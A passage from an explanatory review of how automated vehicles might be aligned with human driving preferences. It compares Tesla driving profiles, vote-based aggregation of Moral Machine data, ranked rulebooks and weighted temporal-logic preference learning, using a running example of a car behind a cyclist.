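The options differ by country. In June 2026, The Driven listed four profiles in Australia, none of them Mad Max. In December, the Chinese car blogger 王工拆车 (2026) described five profiles and a top speed that drivers can adjust with a scroll wheel, in *特斯拉辅助驾驶FSD推送，五种驾驶风格随心切换*. In the Dutch edition of Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, drivers can also set the top speed, as a percentage offset.

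A profile can also include illegal behaviour. InsideEVs reported that the rolling stops Tesla removed in 2022 were available in two of its three profiles at the time, Average and Assertive. The driver's choice of profile therefore determined whether the car obeyed a stop sign.

### Pooling the public's preferences

If a car should follow the public instead, someone has to combine many people's preferences into one decision. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, built a system for this from Moral Machine data. It has four steps:

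1. Collect comparisons. The team used 18,254,285 choices by 1,303,778 people, about 14 each.
2. Fit a model to each person. Each outcome has 23 features, including the number of victims of each type and whether they were crossing legally. The person's weights give every outcome a score, and the larger the difference between two scores, the more likely the person is to choose the higher one.
3. Average everyone's weights to get a single model.
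4. When the car faces a dilemma, use the averaged model to predict how people would rank the available outcomes, then apply a voting rule to those predicted rankings.

In the last step, the car can choose the outcome with the highest average score without counting votes. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that this outcome wins, or at least ties, under any voting rule that treats all voters alike, treats all outcomes alike, and never hurts an outcome for gaining support. Most common rules qualify, including picking the outcome with the most first-choice votes. For two of these rules, they also proved that removing a losing outcome never changes the winner.

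These guarantees depend on the assumption that a person's score for an outcome is a weighted sum of its features plus random noise, and that the noise is independent and equally large for every outcome. The most questionable assumption is that one averaged model can represent the whole population, as if people differed only by random noise. The theorem applies to the votes this model predicts, which may differ from the votes people would cast.

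Averaging changed few decisions in this dataset. The averaged model chose the same outcome as a vote among the individual models in 98.2% of dilemmas with two outcomes and 95.1% of those with ten. But the individual models were rough, because each was fitted to only 14 answers, too few to determine its 23 weights. In a simulation with only ten features, models fitted to 30 answers per person produced the right group decision 84.3% of the time.

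The team expects much of this noise to cancel out across many people. That is plausible for random mistakes, but averaging would not remove a bias that many people share. Moral Machine users, for example, were biased towards high-status people, though many of them rejected this bias when asked directly.

LaCroix objects to using the Moral Machine data for decisions at all, since the project's stated purpose was to describe people's preferences. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) makes the related point that a credible decision is not necessarily an ethical one. Noothigattu and colleagues would use their system only when there was no technical way to avoid the dilemma and no relevant law resolved it. They also acknowledge that the data lacks probabilities and degrees of harm.

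### When the average suits nobody

The cyclist example shows how averaging can go wrong. Suppose half the public is patient and hates crossing solid lines, while the other half is in a hurry and hardly minds crossing them. Both groups give clearance a weight of 2. The patient group gives line crossing a weight of 4 and delay a weight of 0.5, while the hurried group gives them weights of 0.4 and 3.5.

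| | Follow | Cross | Squeeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient group's cost | 0.6 | 4.0 | 1.6 |
| Hurried group's cost | 4.2 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Cost with averaged weights | 2.4 | 2.2 | 1.6 |

The patient group clearly wants the car to follow, and the hurried group clearly wants it to cross. With weights averaged over an even split of the two groups, the car squeezes past. It does the same whenever the patient group makes up between 34% and 72% of the public.

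The theorem doesn't rule this out. If the noisy-choice model is used to convert these costs into votes, the averaged model predicts that squeezing past will get 50% of first choices. The two groups' own models predict only about 25%, less than for either alternative.

Squeezing past is each group's second choice, so it could be called a fair compromise, and averaging never selects an option if both groups prefer the same alternative to it. Compromise makes sense when people are dividing a budget, but here it means passing a cyclist with a gap of 0.7 m. A better system would keep the groups separate and let them vote on the manoeuvres. Noothigattu and colleagues suggest extending their method to a mixture of several models, although their theorem would then no longer apply.

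Averaging can also give minorities less than their share of influence. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) analysed a population of two groups, with identical preferences within each group. It represented the groups' weights as two unit vectors separated by an angle θ. The groups then agree on a fraction 1 − θ/180° of random comparisons.

The averaged arrow points closer to the majority's. If the angle between the two groups' arrows is θ and the averaged arrow lies at an angle φ from the majority's, the minority wins a share φ/θ of the disputed cases. A minority that makes up 30% of the population wins about 26% of the disputes if the groups agree on half of all comparisons, but only about 13% if they agree on a sixth. The minority's share therefore falls as the groups disagree more.

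The result is worse if people can exaggerate their preferences. The majority can report weights that offset the minority's, making the average exactly what the majority wants. Feffer and colleagues show that whenever this strategic reporting has a stable outcome, the majority gets its way in every dispute.

One alternative is to pick a random person for each decision and follow their preferences. Nobody then gains by lying about what they prefer, and each group gets its way in proportion to its size, on average. But a car that waited behind one cyclist and squeezed past the next would be hard for other road users to predict. Feffer and colleagues also discuss methods based on medians, which are harder to manipulate, and recommend deliberation between the groups. Deliberation seems the most promising for driving, because the people deciding could hear from cyclists before choosing how much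 room the car should leave them.

### People outside the car

A passenger's choice of speed or gap affects people who had no say in it. Among MAVERIC's test participants, average speed ranged from 54.5 mph at the cautious end of the aggression scale to 78.6 mph at the aggressive end. Driving at 78.6 mph instead of the 55 mph limit saves a little over three minutes on a ten-mile trip. It also doubles the car's kinetic energy, which makes a crash more dangerous for everyone involved, including people outside the car who don't benefit from the time saved.

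*Drive My Way* shows the same effect in more detail. In a simulated emergency-braking scenario, an aggressive instruction raised the car's average speed from 8.1 to 9.6 m/s and cut its average distance to the vehicle ahead from 18.9 to 17.1 m, which reduces the time gap from about 2.3 to 1.8 seconds. The driving score, which falls when a car breaks rules or fails to finish its route, dropped from 95.1 to 84.0. In other scenes, when passengers were in a hurry, the car overtook into the oncoming lane earlier and turned left through tighter gaps. The evaluators rated safety, but the study did not assess how oncoming drivers would feel.

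Drivers have always imposed risks like these on each other. One defence is that the risk is mutual and everyone gains from travelling quickly. This works reasonably well between cars, but cyclists and children walking to school put a car's passengers in almost no danger. In October 2026, the US road safety regulator was reviewing a petition claiming that Tesla's robotaxis speed in active school zones (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*). The claim may prove wrong, but a regulator is one of the few bodies that can act for people outside the car.

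Developers could also consult those people directly. Noothigattu and colleagues describe a related system for 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that distributes donated food. Its few dozen voters represent donors, recipient organisations, volunteers and staff. Many answered up to 100 comparisons, and models trained on their answers predicted their choices with roughly 90% accuracy.

A similar panel for driving could include cyclists, pedestrians and residents as well as car users. Someone would still have to decide how much each group's votes count. If the panel mirrored the population and averaged its preferences, a small group such as regular cyclists would have little influence over how much space cars leave when passing them.

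### Personal, public or regional standards

The case for personal choice is that people want different things and will reject a car that ignores their preferences. IT之家 reports that an unsuitable speed is a common reason for Tesla owners to take over. An owner who switches the system off because it is too slow may then drive faster than any of its profiles would. Many preferences, such as how gently the car accelerates from a standstill, also barely affect anyone else.

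Whether passengers should choose how the car drives depends on the limits placed on their choices. If they can choose anything legal, they can still cut into the safety margins of other drivers and cyclists. A sensible policy would let passengers choose freely where the effects stay inside the car, and set public limits on speed, clearance and gaps between vehicles. Tesla's profiles don't separate these choices, since one setting controls both how the ride feels and how fast the car approaches other people.

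Supporters of a single public standard can argue that road users need to predict what a car will do, and that their safety shouldn't depend on whether its passenger is late. A standard also prevents an escalation in which everyone picks the assertive profile because other cars keep pushing in. Participants in Bonnefon and colleagues' research wanted other people to have cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save others, but didn't want such cars themselves. This suggests that individual choice could leave everyone less safe than they would like.

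The quality of a public standard depends on how people's preferences are combined. Averaging can produce a manoeuvre nobody wants, and a majority vote can ignore cyclists. A minimum passing distance avoids both problems and protects cyclists however few of them vote. The car can still either follow the cyclist or cross the centre line to overtake.

Regional standards can fit local laws and expectations. A car that always waits for a large gap may never get into a busy roundabout where drivers expect others to push in. Moral Machine preferences also varied by region, and Tesla already offers different profiles in different countries.

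The evidence on regional values is weak, however. For example, the difference in courtesy between American and German roundabouts may have little to do with culture. A regional average can hide as much disagreement as a global one, and local habits may include close passes that residents would not defend. It makes sense for regions to differ on whether a car may cross a solid line, because that depends on local law, but there is much less reason for them to differ on how close it may come to a cyclist, since cyclists are equally easy to injure everywhere.

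## Writing values down as ranked rules and fitting them to human judgments

A regulator might want every car to leave cyclists the same room but let each country decide when a car may cross a solid line. Giving each rule a weight makes this awkward, because changing one weight can affect how cars follow the other rules. If one country raised the weight on the line far enough, cars stuck for a long time behind a cyclist would start squeezing past instead of crossing the line. A rulebook avoids this by ranking the rules by priority. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues introduced rulebooks in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* and used them to specify how the cars of their company, nuTonomy, should behave.

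### How a rulebook ranks trajectories

Each rule in a rulebook is a violation score, which is zero if a trajectory obeys the rule and increases with how badly the trajectory breaks it. The score for a speed limit could be the time the car spends above the limit, and the score for harm to people could be the kinetic energy that a crash transfers to their bodies. Censi and colleagues advise against scores that record only whether the car broke the rule, because a car sometimes has good reason to break a rule and should then break it as little as possible. For the same reason, a rulebook doesn't forbid any trajectory outright, so the car can take the least bad option when every option is bad.

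The rulebook's author then ranks the rules in a partial order, which can leave some pairs unranked. Trajectory A is at least as good as trajectory B if, for every rule that A breaks more badly than B, B breaks some higher-ranked rule more badly than A. When every rule has its own rank, the better trajectory is the one that does better on the highest-ranked rule where they differ.

Suppose the rulebook for the car behind the cyclist ranks clearance first, staying on the correct side of the road second and progress third. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that also searches simulated traffic for driving failures, summarises such an order by giving each rule an error weight of 2^m, where m is the number of rules ranked below it. A trajectory's error value is the sum of the weights of the rules it breaks.

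| Option | Clearance (weight 4) | Correct side (weight 2) | Progress (weight 1) | Error value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | Obeys | Obeys | Breaks | 1 |
| Cross | Obeys | Breaks | Obeys | 2 |
| Squeeze | Breaks | Obeys | Obeys | 4 |

Because the weights double at each step, breaking one rule always counts for more than breaking all the rules below it combined. The error value doesn't measure how badly a trajectory breaks a rule, so the violation scores are needed to distinguish two trajectories that break the same rule.

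The car follows because following has the lowest error value. But 60 of the 100 invented raters preferred crossing to following for 12 seconds, so the rulebook's choice matches the minority's preference. Its ranking matches the majority's on the other pair, where 90 raters preferred crossing to squeezing past.

An engineer can trace the disagreement to a single priority, which ranks staying on the correct side of the road above making progress. The ranking also implies that the car would never cross the line just to save time, whether the wait was 12 seconds or 12 minutes, although nobody has asked the raters about this. Learned weights have implications like this too, but someone has to calculate them.

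Swapping the two lower rules would make the car cross, but it would then cross a solid line even to save one second. It might be better to rank a progress rule above the rule about staying on the correct side, and have it count only waits of more than ten seconds. The car would then follow the cyclist if the wait is six seconds and cross if it is twelve. The ten-second threshold sets how much delay justifies crossing the line, as the line weight did, so ranked rules still need such numbers. But ranking does stop the car from giving up clearance to save time. If a van blocks the opposite lane, the car waits behind the cyclist as long as it has to, whereas the planner with the original weights squeezed past once the delay exceeded 40 seconds.

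The regulator could also leave the rules for correct side and progress unranked relative to each other. Following and crossing would both still rank above squeezing past, and each country could choose between them. Censi and colleagues designed rulebooks for this kind of refinement. A local authority or manufacturer can rank two unranked rules, merge rules of equal rank into a weighted sum, or add a new rule below all the others. The team proved that none of these changes reverses a strict preference in the original rulebook.

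### One priority can decide a crash

Censi and colleagues tested different rule rankings on the planner of nuTonomy's research car, a Renault Zoe. In one test, the car had to pass a stationary vehicle. When lane keeping ranked above clearance, the planned path stayed in the lane and passed too close to the vehicle. When clearance ranked above lane keeping, the path crossed the lane boundary to leave enough room.

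Another test made a collision unavoidable. The planner received false data in which two vehicles suddenly appeared about 12 m ahead, one in each lane, while the car was travelling at 9.5 m/s with limited braking. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the planner swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more distance to brake and would hit the other vehicle more slowly. After the team added a higher-ranked rule against collisions in which the car is at fault, the planner stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle driving against traffic.

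The second rulebook allows a harder impact if that avoids blame. People may disagree with this choice, but they can see that it was made. Censi and colleagues argue that national regulations, not engineers, should set the priorities for safety and liability after an informed public debate.

### Ranked rules against learned models

Helou and colleagues used their annotators' comparisons of simulated drives to test a rulebook against models trained on those comparisons. Experts had written and ranked the rulebook's 14 rules without seeing the comparisons. The trained models received the same 14 violation scores as the rulebook, so the test compares ways of combining the rules rather than ways of measuring driving.

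One of those models, logistic regression, is a weighted sum like the cost functions in earlier sections. A decision tree checks one rule after another until it reaches an answer. A random forest takes a majority vote among many such trees, which lets it capture complicated interactions but makes it very hard to interpret.

The rulebook left 118 of the 1,682 pairs unranked, mostly because the drives broke the rules on left and right clearance, which were themselves unranked. The team trained a small decision tree to rank those pairs and tested all the trained models on scenarios not used in training.

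| Model | All pairs | Pairs with a 50–60% majority | Pairs with a 90–100% majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree alone | 76.4% | 56.5% | 86.4% |
| Rulebook with decision tree | 78.4% | 57.4% | 86.8% |
| Logistic regression | 79.1% | 54.3% | 90.4% |
| Random forest | 82.3% | 60.9% | 93.3% |

The overall scores have margins of two to four points, so the gap between the rulebook and logistic regression means little. Replacing weights with a strict order seems to hardly reduce accuracy on average. The random forest scores only about four points higher than the rulebook and remains below the median annotator's 84.1%.

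The last column, however, shows that the rulebook was wrong about twice as often as the random forest on pairs where annotators were nearly unanimous. The results for each level of agreement imply that over 40% of the rulebook's errors were on pairs where at least 80% of annotators agreed, so noisy labels cannot explain all of its errors.

Strict priority is one cause. The annotators unanimously preferred drifting slightly onto the wrong side of the road to passing very close to another vehicle, but the rulebook places staying on the correct side above clearance to vehicles, so it ranks the close pass as better however slight the drift. Helou and colleagues suggest ignoring violations of a higher rule that fall below a threshold learned from data.

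Logistic regression and the random forest made a worse mistake. In the pair where one car hit a vehicle and the other hit a pedestrian, both models chose the collision with the pedestrian, unlike most annotators. The rulebook cannot make this mistake, because its top rule is to avoid hitting vulnerable road users. Helou and colleagues argue that it is therefore safer than the random forest. This seems right, so a developer shouldn't choose between the models on average accuracy alone.

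### Tuning the order

Chang and colleagues built a larger rulebook with 19 rules. Because there are more than 10³⁵ ways to order 19 rules, they sorted them into seven groups and ranked the groups. They left out progress and comfort when they tested the rulebook on the Reasonable Crowd data, because of the dataset's limitations. Of the other five groups, safety-critical rules came first, followed by road compliance, rules that make traffic safer and smoother, rules that make the car predictable to others, and precautionary measures.

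Without any tuning, this rulebook agreed with the labels 80.9% of the time. The team says it designed the rulebook independently of the dataset, although it could draw on Helou and colleagues' published analysis of which rules needed work. Tuning thresholds, such as the minimum clearance, raised agreement to 81.8%. For the tuning, the team used the earlier study's split between training and test data, so the result is comparable with the random forest's 82.3%.

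The team then tuned the order separately for each of the 92 scenarios. Safety-critical rules stayed on top, while an algorithm swapped the other groups whenever a swap improved agreement with the annotators. The score rose to 85.1% when the algorithm could swap only neighbouring groups and to 86.0% when it could swap any two, both above the median annotator's score.

But these last two figures don't show how well the rulebook would predict new judgments. The algorithm measures agreement on the same labels it uses to choose the order, and Chang and colleagues describe no held-out data for this test. Four groups can be ordered in 24 ways, and the average scenario has only 18 pairs. An improvement of five percentage points is about 84 pairs, or less than one per scenario. Picking the best of 24 orders for each scenario could produce much of that by chance.

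The team takes the result as confirmation that people's priorities depend on context. That may be true, but a convincing test would require tuning the order on some of a scenario's pairs and scoring it on the rest. In practice, a car in a new situation also has no labels to tune on, so it would need another way to decide which order applies.

### Who caused the close pass

In one scenario, several pedestrians come close to the car. The original order ranks clearance above predictability, so it favours evasive manoeuvres such as changing lanes. Most annotators preferred the car to stay on course, and the tuned order for that scenario puts predictability first, which may hint at what the original rulebook lacked.

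Chang and colleagues explain this by responsibility, because the pedestrians had closed the gap, not the car. The annotators gave no reasons, so they may just have disliked the sudden manoeuvre. But if responsibility is the explanation, reordering the groups is a clumsy solution, because it would also give lower priority to cases where the car itself drove too close to the pedestrians. Splitting the clearance rule in two would be better, with a high priority for gaps that the car closes and a lower one for gaps that other people close. The team suggests this distinction, and Censi and colleagues had already made a similar one for collisions.

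The exact definition of a rule can matter as much as its rank. Chang and colleagues changed three definitions, one at a time, and counted how often the rulebook's choice changed and how often a different rule decided the comparison.

| Change in definition | Accuracy | Pairs with a different choice | Pairs with a different deciding rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.97% | – | – |
| Add up clearance violations instead of taking the largest | 80.92% | 6 | 1 |
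| Sort vehicles into front, left and right by the car's heading instead of its future path | 81.63% | 23 | 251 |
| Check whether the car's centre, instead of its whole body, is on the correct side | 78.95% | 69 | 171 |

The last change could reverse the car's decision when it is behind the cyclist. Suppose the car can leave 1.5 m of clearance while its centre stays on its own side of the line. Crossing the line then breaks no rule under the new definition and has an error value of 0, so the car crosses even though the priorities haven't changed.

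The change from path to heading is more worrying for anyone who wants to use a rulebook to explain a car's decisions. Accuracy changed by less than one percentage point, but the deciding rule changed in 15% of pairs. A manufacturer could give a regulator a different explanation for the same manoeuvre just by changing how its software defines "in front".

### Where the rules come from

Traffic law is the obvious source of rules, but it is long and differs between places. *Driving with Regulation* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks up the relevant law for each scene. A vision-language model describes what the cameras show, and software searches statutes, city rules, driving manuals and court cases for matching passages. A language model then checks each possible action against these passages, treating binding rules separately from safety guidelines. For example, it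 classified accelerating towards a clear pedestrian crossing in Boston as legal but unsafe. It also correctly rejected a right turn at a red light in Singapore, although such turns are often legal in the US.

The team tested the system on written scenarios from Boston, Los Angeles and Singapore. On the hard scenarios, GPT-4o judged the legality of actions correctly 86% of the time from its own knowledge and 95% with the retrieved rules. The full system reached 99%. In real driving scenes, its accuracy was between 91% and 95%, depending on the city. Some of the errors came from mistaking solid lane markings for broken ones, a distinction that matters when the car is behind the cyclist.

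This approach finds rules but does not rank them. The system keeps only actions that are both legal and safe, so in the cyclist example the car would have to follow. If no action passed both tests, the system would have no order of priority for choosing one.

People can identify considerations that the law leaves out. Suryana and colleagues asked their 18 experts open questions about what an automated car should take into account, then sorted the answers into 13 categories of reasons. Several, such as emissions, passenger comfort and not appearing threatening, are unlikely to be in a traffic code.

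The interviews also suggest that the invented rulebook has the wrong priorities. Several experts said the car should overtake the cyclist despite the double yellow line. Only one said outright that it should stay behind the cyclist, and that expert was the only one with a background in automated vehicle law. Another pointed out that in the UK it is legal to pass a cyclist riding below 10 mph, and the rule on crossing lines could include this exception.

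Experts gave safety as a reason both for following the cyclist and for overtaking. Some would follow to avoid a risky manoeuvre, while others would overtake because holding up traffic creates other risks. Some also noted that a car close behind can make a cyclist uncomfortable. Before "safety first" can settle the choice, someone has to decide which dangers the safety rules measure, and the invented rulebook has no rule about how closely the car may follow. Suryana and colleagues conclude that fixed hierarchies are difficult to implement and that cars need to weigh reasons flexibly.

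In *A methodology for ethical decision-making in automated vehicles*, Gros, Werkhoven and colleagues (2025) adapted an initial list of 11 considerations from medical ethics. One hundred participants read traffic scenarios, some with lives at stake and some from everyday driving, and rated the relevance of each consideration from 1 to 5.

| Consideration | Life-or-death scenarios | Everyday scenarios |
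|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 4.61 | 3.91 |
| Psychological harm | 3.69 | 2.81 |
| Legality of the car's action | 2.42 | 3.07 |
| Damage to the car | 2.01 | 3.80 |
| Arrival time | 1.99 | 2.37 |

Participants could also propose their own considerations. They were almost evenly split on whether the list was complete, and their suggestions led the team to add environmental harm and energy efficiency.

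Gros and colleagues conclude that cars should not use a fixed, universal hierarchy. Their results seem to support a more limited conclusion, because physical harm came first in both kinds of scenario and only the order below it changed. This fits Censi and colleagues' view that safety belongs at the top and comfort at the bottom, while most priorities in between are open to debate. The participants were students and university staff under 35, and they rated relevance rather than priority, so someone could rate arrival time as relevant and still believe that it should never outweigh the law.

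### Finding what the rules miss

People can list only the considerations that occur to them. Another way to find missing rules is to study the cases that an explicit model gets wrong, but in a large dataset many of the biggest errors are noise. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, express the problem like this:

average squared error against the data = average squared error against the true pattern + variance of the noise

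In one Moral Machine dilemma, for example, more than 99% of 649 users apparently chose to kill four people rather than a dog and three cats. The explicit model strongly predicted the opposite. A researcher who started with the model's largest errors might try to explain a preference for pets that probably doesn't exist.

Scientific regret minimisation gets around this by using a second, more flexible model as a guide:

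1. Train a flexible model, such as a neural network, on all the data.
2. Fit a simple, readable model to the same data.
3. Look for cases where the two models' predictions differ most, and work out what the readable model is missing.
4. Add that as a new feature and repeat until the predictions are close.

In the dilemma with the pets, the neural network's predictions largely matched the explicit model's, so there was nothing to explain. The method works when the network's errors are small enough relative to the noise in the data. As a rough test, Agrawal and colleagues require the network to predict people's choices better than the explicit model does.

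*Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019), an earlier version of the work, describes one round of the process on 12.5 million decisions. The readable model gave each character a value and added penalties for crossing illegally and for making the car swerve. It predicted 76.3% of choices correctly, compared with 77.4% for a neural network. The network needed more than 100,000 decisions to outperform the readable model.

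In one case where the models differed, the car was heading for a pregnant woman crossing illegally, and the alternative was to hit a cat crossing legally. About 78% of users saved the woman. The network predicted 80%, but the readable model predicted only 41%, because the two penalties together outweighed the difference in value between the woman and the cat. The same weakness lets a weighted sum trade a cyclist's clearance for a shorter delay. The team added a feature for dilemmas between humans and animals, and five more for contrasts such as old against young. This raised the readable model's accuracy to 77.1%, which closed most of the gap with the network, and the model was still easy to read.

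Further rounds found subtler patterns. For example, the preference for humans over animals weakened when all the humans were criminals. Agrawal and colleagues confirmed this pattern and two others, both about responsibility, in separate preregistered experiments. The method finds whatever predicts people's judgments, including attitudes that few people would want in a car. Because the model is readable, a developer can recognise a feature that reflects such an attitude and leave it out.

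The same approach could help with rulebooks for ordinary driving. The random forest predicted the Reasonable Crowd labels better than the readable models did, so it passes the rough test. Helou and colleagues inspected the comparisons themselves and found that they needed rules on comfort and on yielding at pedestrian crossings. They also found that their required clearance to pedestrians on the pavement was probably too large, since none of 14 annotators preferred the car that changed lanes to achieve it. A list of pairs where the random forest's confident predictions differed from the rulebook's ranking might reveal more gaps. The list could also include the pair in which the forest ranked hitting a pedestrian as the better option, so a person would have to review every proposed change.

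### Can rules cover every context?

The experts' doubts about fixed hierarchies, the shifting relevance ratings and the pedestrian scenario all support the objection that no list of rules can anticipate every situation. The list also has to be long. nuTonomy's cars used about 15 rules in a limited area, but Censi and colleagues estimated that full coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals.

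A rule can apply in situations its writers did not anticipate. For example, a minimum gap of 1.5 m to cyclists works on roads that no engineer has seen. Cases in which the priorities themselves should change are harder. Chang and colleagues give the example of an ambulance on duty, for which progress may matter more than driving on the correct side of the road. A rulebook can include such exceptions, but the car must reliably detect when each one applies, or it will act on the wrong priorities.

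The objection also applies to learned models. The random forest was trained on simulated drives on two maps where it was always sunny, so its judgments may not hold in the rain. A rulebook at least makes some of its gaps visible, such as the 118 pairs it could not rank, but it doesn't show which rules nobody thought to include. For example, Helou and colleagues used their rulebook to compare drives at pedestrian crossings, though it had no rule about who should yield there.

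To fix such a gap, the developer may need to add a rule near the top of the order, such as one about yielding to pedestrians, or swap two priorities, as in the pedestrian scenario. Censi and colleagues' proof doesn't cover either change, because it covers new rules only at the bottom of the order. After either one, the developer has to check the car's choices again, including in situations where the old order worked well.

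## Learning preferences inside fixed safety rules

A model fitted only to people's comparisons can rank hitting a pedestrian above hitting a vehicle, as Helou and colleagues' random forest did. To avoid this, a developer can write the safety rules by hand and use people's answers only to choose among trajectories that obey them. *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles* (Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues, 2023) expresses the rules in signal temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must hold over time, and learns weights from comparisons. The weights can reorder the trajectories that obey the rules, but they can never rank a trajectory that breaks the rules above one that obeys them.

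### Turning a rule into a number

A formula in signal temporal logic is built from conditions that hold or fail at a single moment, such as a clearance of at least 1 m. The operators "and", "or" and "not" combine conditions. "Always" requires a condition to hold at every moment of a period, "eventually" requires it to hold at some moment, and "until" requires one condition to hold until another does.

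The formula gives every trajectory a number, its robustness, which is positive if the trajectory obeys the formula and negative if it breaks it. The calculation starts with the single conditions and works outwards:

- For a single condition, robustness is the margin. A clearance of 1.5 m beats a 1 m limit by 0.5.
- "And" takes the smallest value among its parts, and "or" takes the largest.
- "Always" takes the smallest value over the period, and "eventually" takes the largest.
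- "Not" reverses the sign.

If the gap to the cyclist is 3 m, then 1.5 m, then 2 m, the rule "always at least 1 m" has a robustness of 0.5. If the gap shrinks to 0.7 m at any moment, the robustness is −0.3, however large the gap is the rest of the time.

Suppose the car behind the cyclist must always keep at least 1 m of clearance and must be delayed by less than 15 seconds. The developer divides the delay margin by 15 to make seconds comparable with metres. Following at a distance of 8 m with a delay of 12 seconds then has a clearance margin of 7 and a delay margin of 0.2. Crossing the line has margins of 0.5 and 1, and squeezing past has margins of −0.3 and 1.

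### Why weights cannot reward breaking a rule

Plain robustness ranks the options the same way for everyone. Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta (2020), in *Specifying User Preferences using Weighted Signal Temporal Logic*, added weights so that some conditions or moments could matter more than others. Karagulle and colleagues use a simpler version that multiplies each part by a positive weight before taking the minimum or maximum. In the cyclist example, this gives

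score = min(w₁ × clearance margin, w₂ × delay margin)

| Option | Clearance margin | Delay margin | Score with weights (1, 1) | Score with weights (0.1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | 7 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Cross | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Squeeze | −0.3 | 1 | −0.3 | −0.03 |

Crossing scores better when the weights are equal, and following scores better when the clearance weight falls to 0.1. The two options score equally when the clearance weight is 0.4 times the delay weight, so a person who prefers following has a clearance-to-delay weight ratio below 0.4.

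No positive weights can make squeezing past score highest. Its margin of −0.3 stays negative when multiplied by a positive weight, and the minimum can't be higher than that, so its score is negative. Following and crossing have only positive margins, so their scores stay positive. The same reasoning applies to longer formulas, one operator at a time, because positive weights never change the sign of the inputs to a minimum or maximum. Logicians call this property soundness. The weighted sum from earlier sections lacks it, so a low enough clearance weight made the car squeeze past.

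If someone prefers squeezing past, the method can't fit that answer. It looks for weights that agree with as many of the other answers as possible.

A clearance weight of 0.1 makes the car more cautious, because the minimum selects the smallest weighted margin. A reader could easily take so low a weight to mean that clearance hardly matters. Karagulle, Ozay and colleagues point out in *Incorporating Logic in Online Preference Learning for Safe Personalization of Autonomous Vehicles* that the smaller weight is decisive in an "and" formula, while the larger one can be decisive after a "not". Because the weights are easy to misread, an engineer should inspect the resulting rankings instead.

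Taking a minimum also limits which preferences the method can represent. Karagulle, Cardona and colleagues (2026), in *Expressive Power of WSTL Formulas for Learning to Rank*, give an example with two conditions joined by "and" and four trajectories that satisfy both. There are 24 ways to rank four trajectories, but changing the weights produces only seven. Writing the formula twice, joined by "or" and with separate weights, makes all 24 possible without changing which trajectories satisfy the formula. Joining the two copies with "and" doesn't help. A developer could therefore get a poor fit from a correct rule because of how it was written.

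### The pilot study

Karagulle and colleagues tested their method in 2023 with eight people aged 25 to 35 and two simulated scenarios, one where the car approached a stop sign and one where it approached a crossing with a pedestrian on it. For each scenario, the team generated 100 trajectories that obeyed the traffic rule and made 50 pairs in which the two trajectories looked clearly different. Participants chose the one they preferred in each pair.

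The stop sign caused a problem because a stationary car meets the rule that speed must equal zero exactly, with no positive margin. Every lawful trajectory would have scored zero, and changing the weights couldn't have ranked one above another. The team replaced the speed condition with a signal that is plus infinity when the car has stopped and minus infinity when it hasn't. The other conditions then determine the ranking of lawful stops, and a rolling stop ranks below all of them.

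To find the weights, the team drew 1,000 random sets and kept the one that agreed with the most training answers. It also tried adjusting the weights step by step, but this was slower and did not finish for the pedestrian scenario. The team compared the approach with a Bradley-Terry model and a support vector machine, a standard classifier. Each method learned from 35 of a person's answers and predicted the other 15, and the team repeated this with ten random splits.

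| Method | Correct predictions, stop sign | Correct predictions, pedestrian crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted logic, random search | 77.0% | 91.4% |
| Weighted logic, step-by-step adjustment | 72.4% | – |
| Bradley-Terry model | 75.7% | 88.4% |
| Support vector machine | 76.7% | 88.7% |

With eight people and 15 test answers per split, differences of one to three percentage points mean little. The results mainly show that the safety guarantee did not noticeably reduce accuracy. Some errors also reflect the participants' inconsistency, because all the methods did worse for people who changed their answers when they saw the stop-sign questions again.

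The team tested whether each method would prefer a lawful trajectory to one that broke the stop-sign rule. After training only on lawful pairs, the Bradley-Terry model chose the unlawful trajectory in 60% of 100 test pairs and the support vector machine in 69%. Weighted logic never chose it, as the proof guarantees. Adding 50 pairs of lawful and unlawful trajectories to the training data cut unlawful choices on 50 new pairs to 13% for the Bradley-Terry model and to none for the support vector machine.

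These figures come from one participant's answers in one scenario, so they don't show how often ordinary preference learners make unsafe choices in general. The failure is unsurprising, since every trajectory in the original training data obeyed the rule and nothing taught the learners that running a stop sign is bad. A developer could get the same guarantee by rejecting unlawful trajectories first and letting an ordinary learner rank the rest, but the study did not include this fairer baseline. Unlike that approach, weighted logic combines the rules and the preferences in a single formula, which control software can use to generate new trajectories.

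### Fewer questions

Comparing even 50 pairs could overwhelm participants, so in its next study, in 2024, the team asked no more than 12 questions, choosing each for its expected information gain. Eleven people sat in a driving simulator and compared replays of cars approaching a pedestrian crossing or overtaking on a motorway. Professional racing drivers had recorded 17 lawful trajectories for each scenario, in styles such as "aggressive" and "cautious".

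The learned weights agreed with 94% of the answers used for training and 79% of the answers to three further questions per scenario. Agreement on the further questions rose to 86% when the software's calculated confidence in the weights was high. This is encouraging for such a short questionnaire, but every further question compared the trajectory that the weights ranked highest with another one. These comparisons included the lowest-ranked trajectory, which should be an easy case if the weights are roughly right, so the results are weaker evidence of how well the weights predict choices between similarly ranked trajectories. The simulator's motion was also switched off, so participants could not feel the braking.

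### Finding the best weights

Random search may miss the best weights, and it can't prove that the weights it finds are the best. An exact search is difficult because weights multiply each other in nested formulas. If "always" has one weight and a condition inside it has another, the score depends on their product, and most efficient solvers handle products of unknowns poorly.

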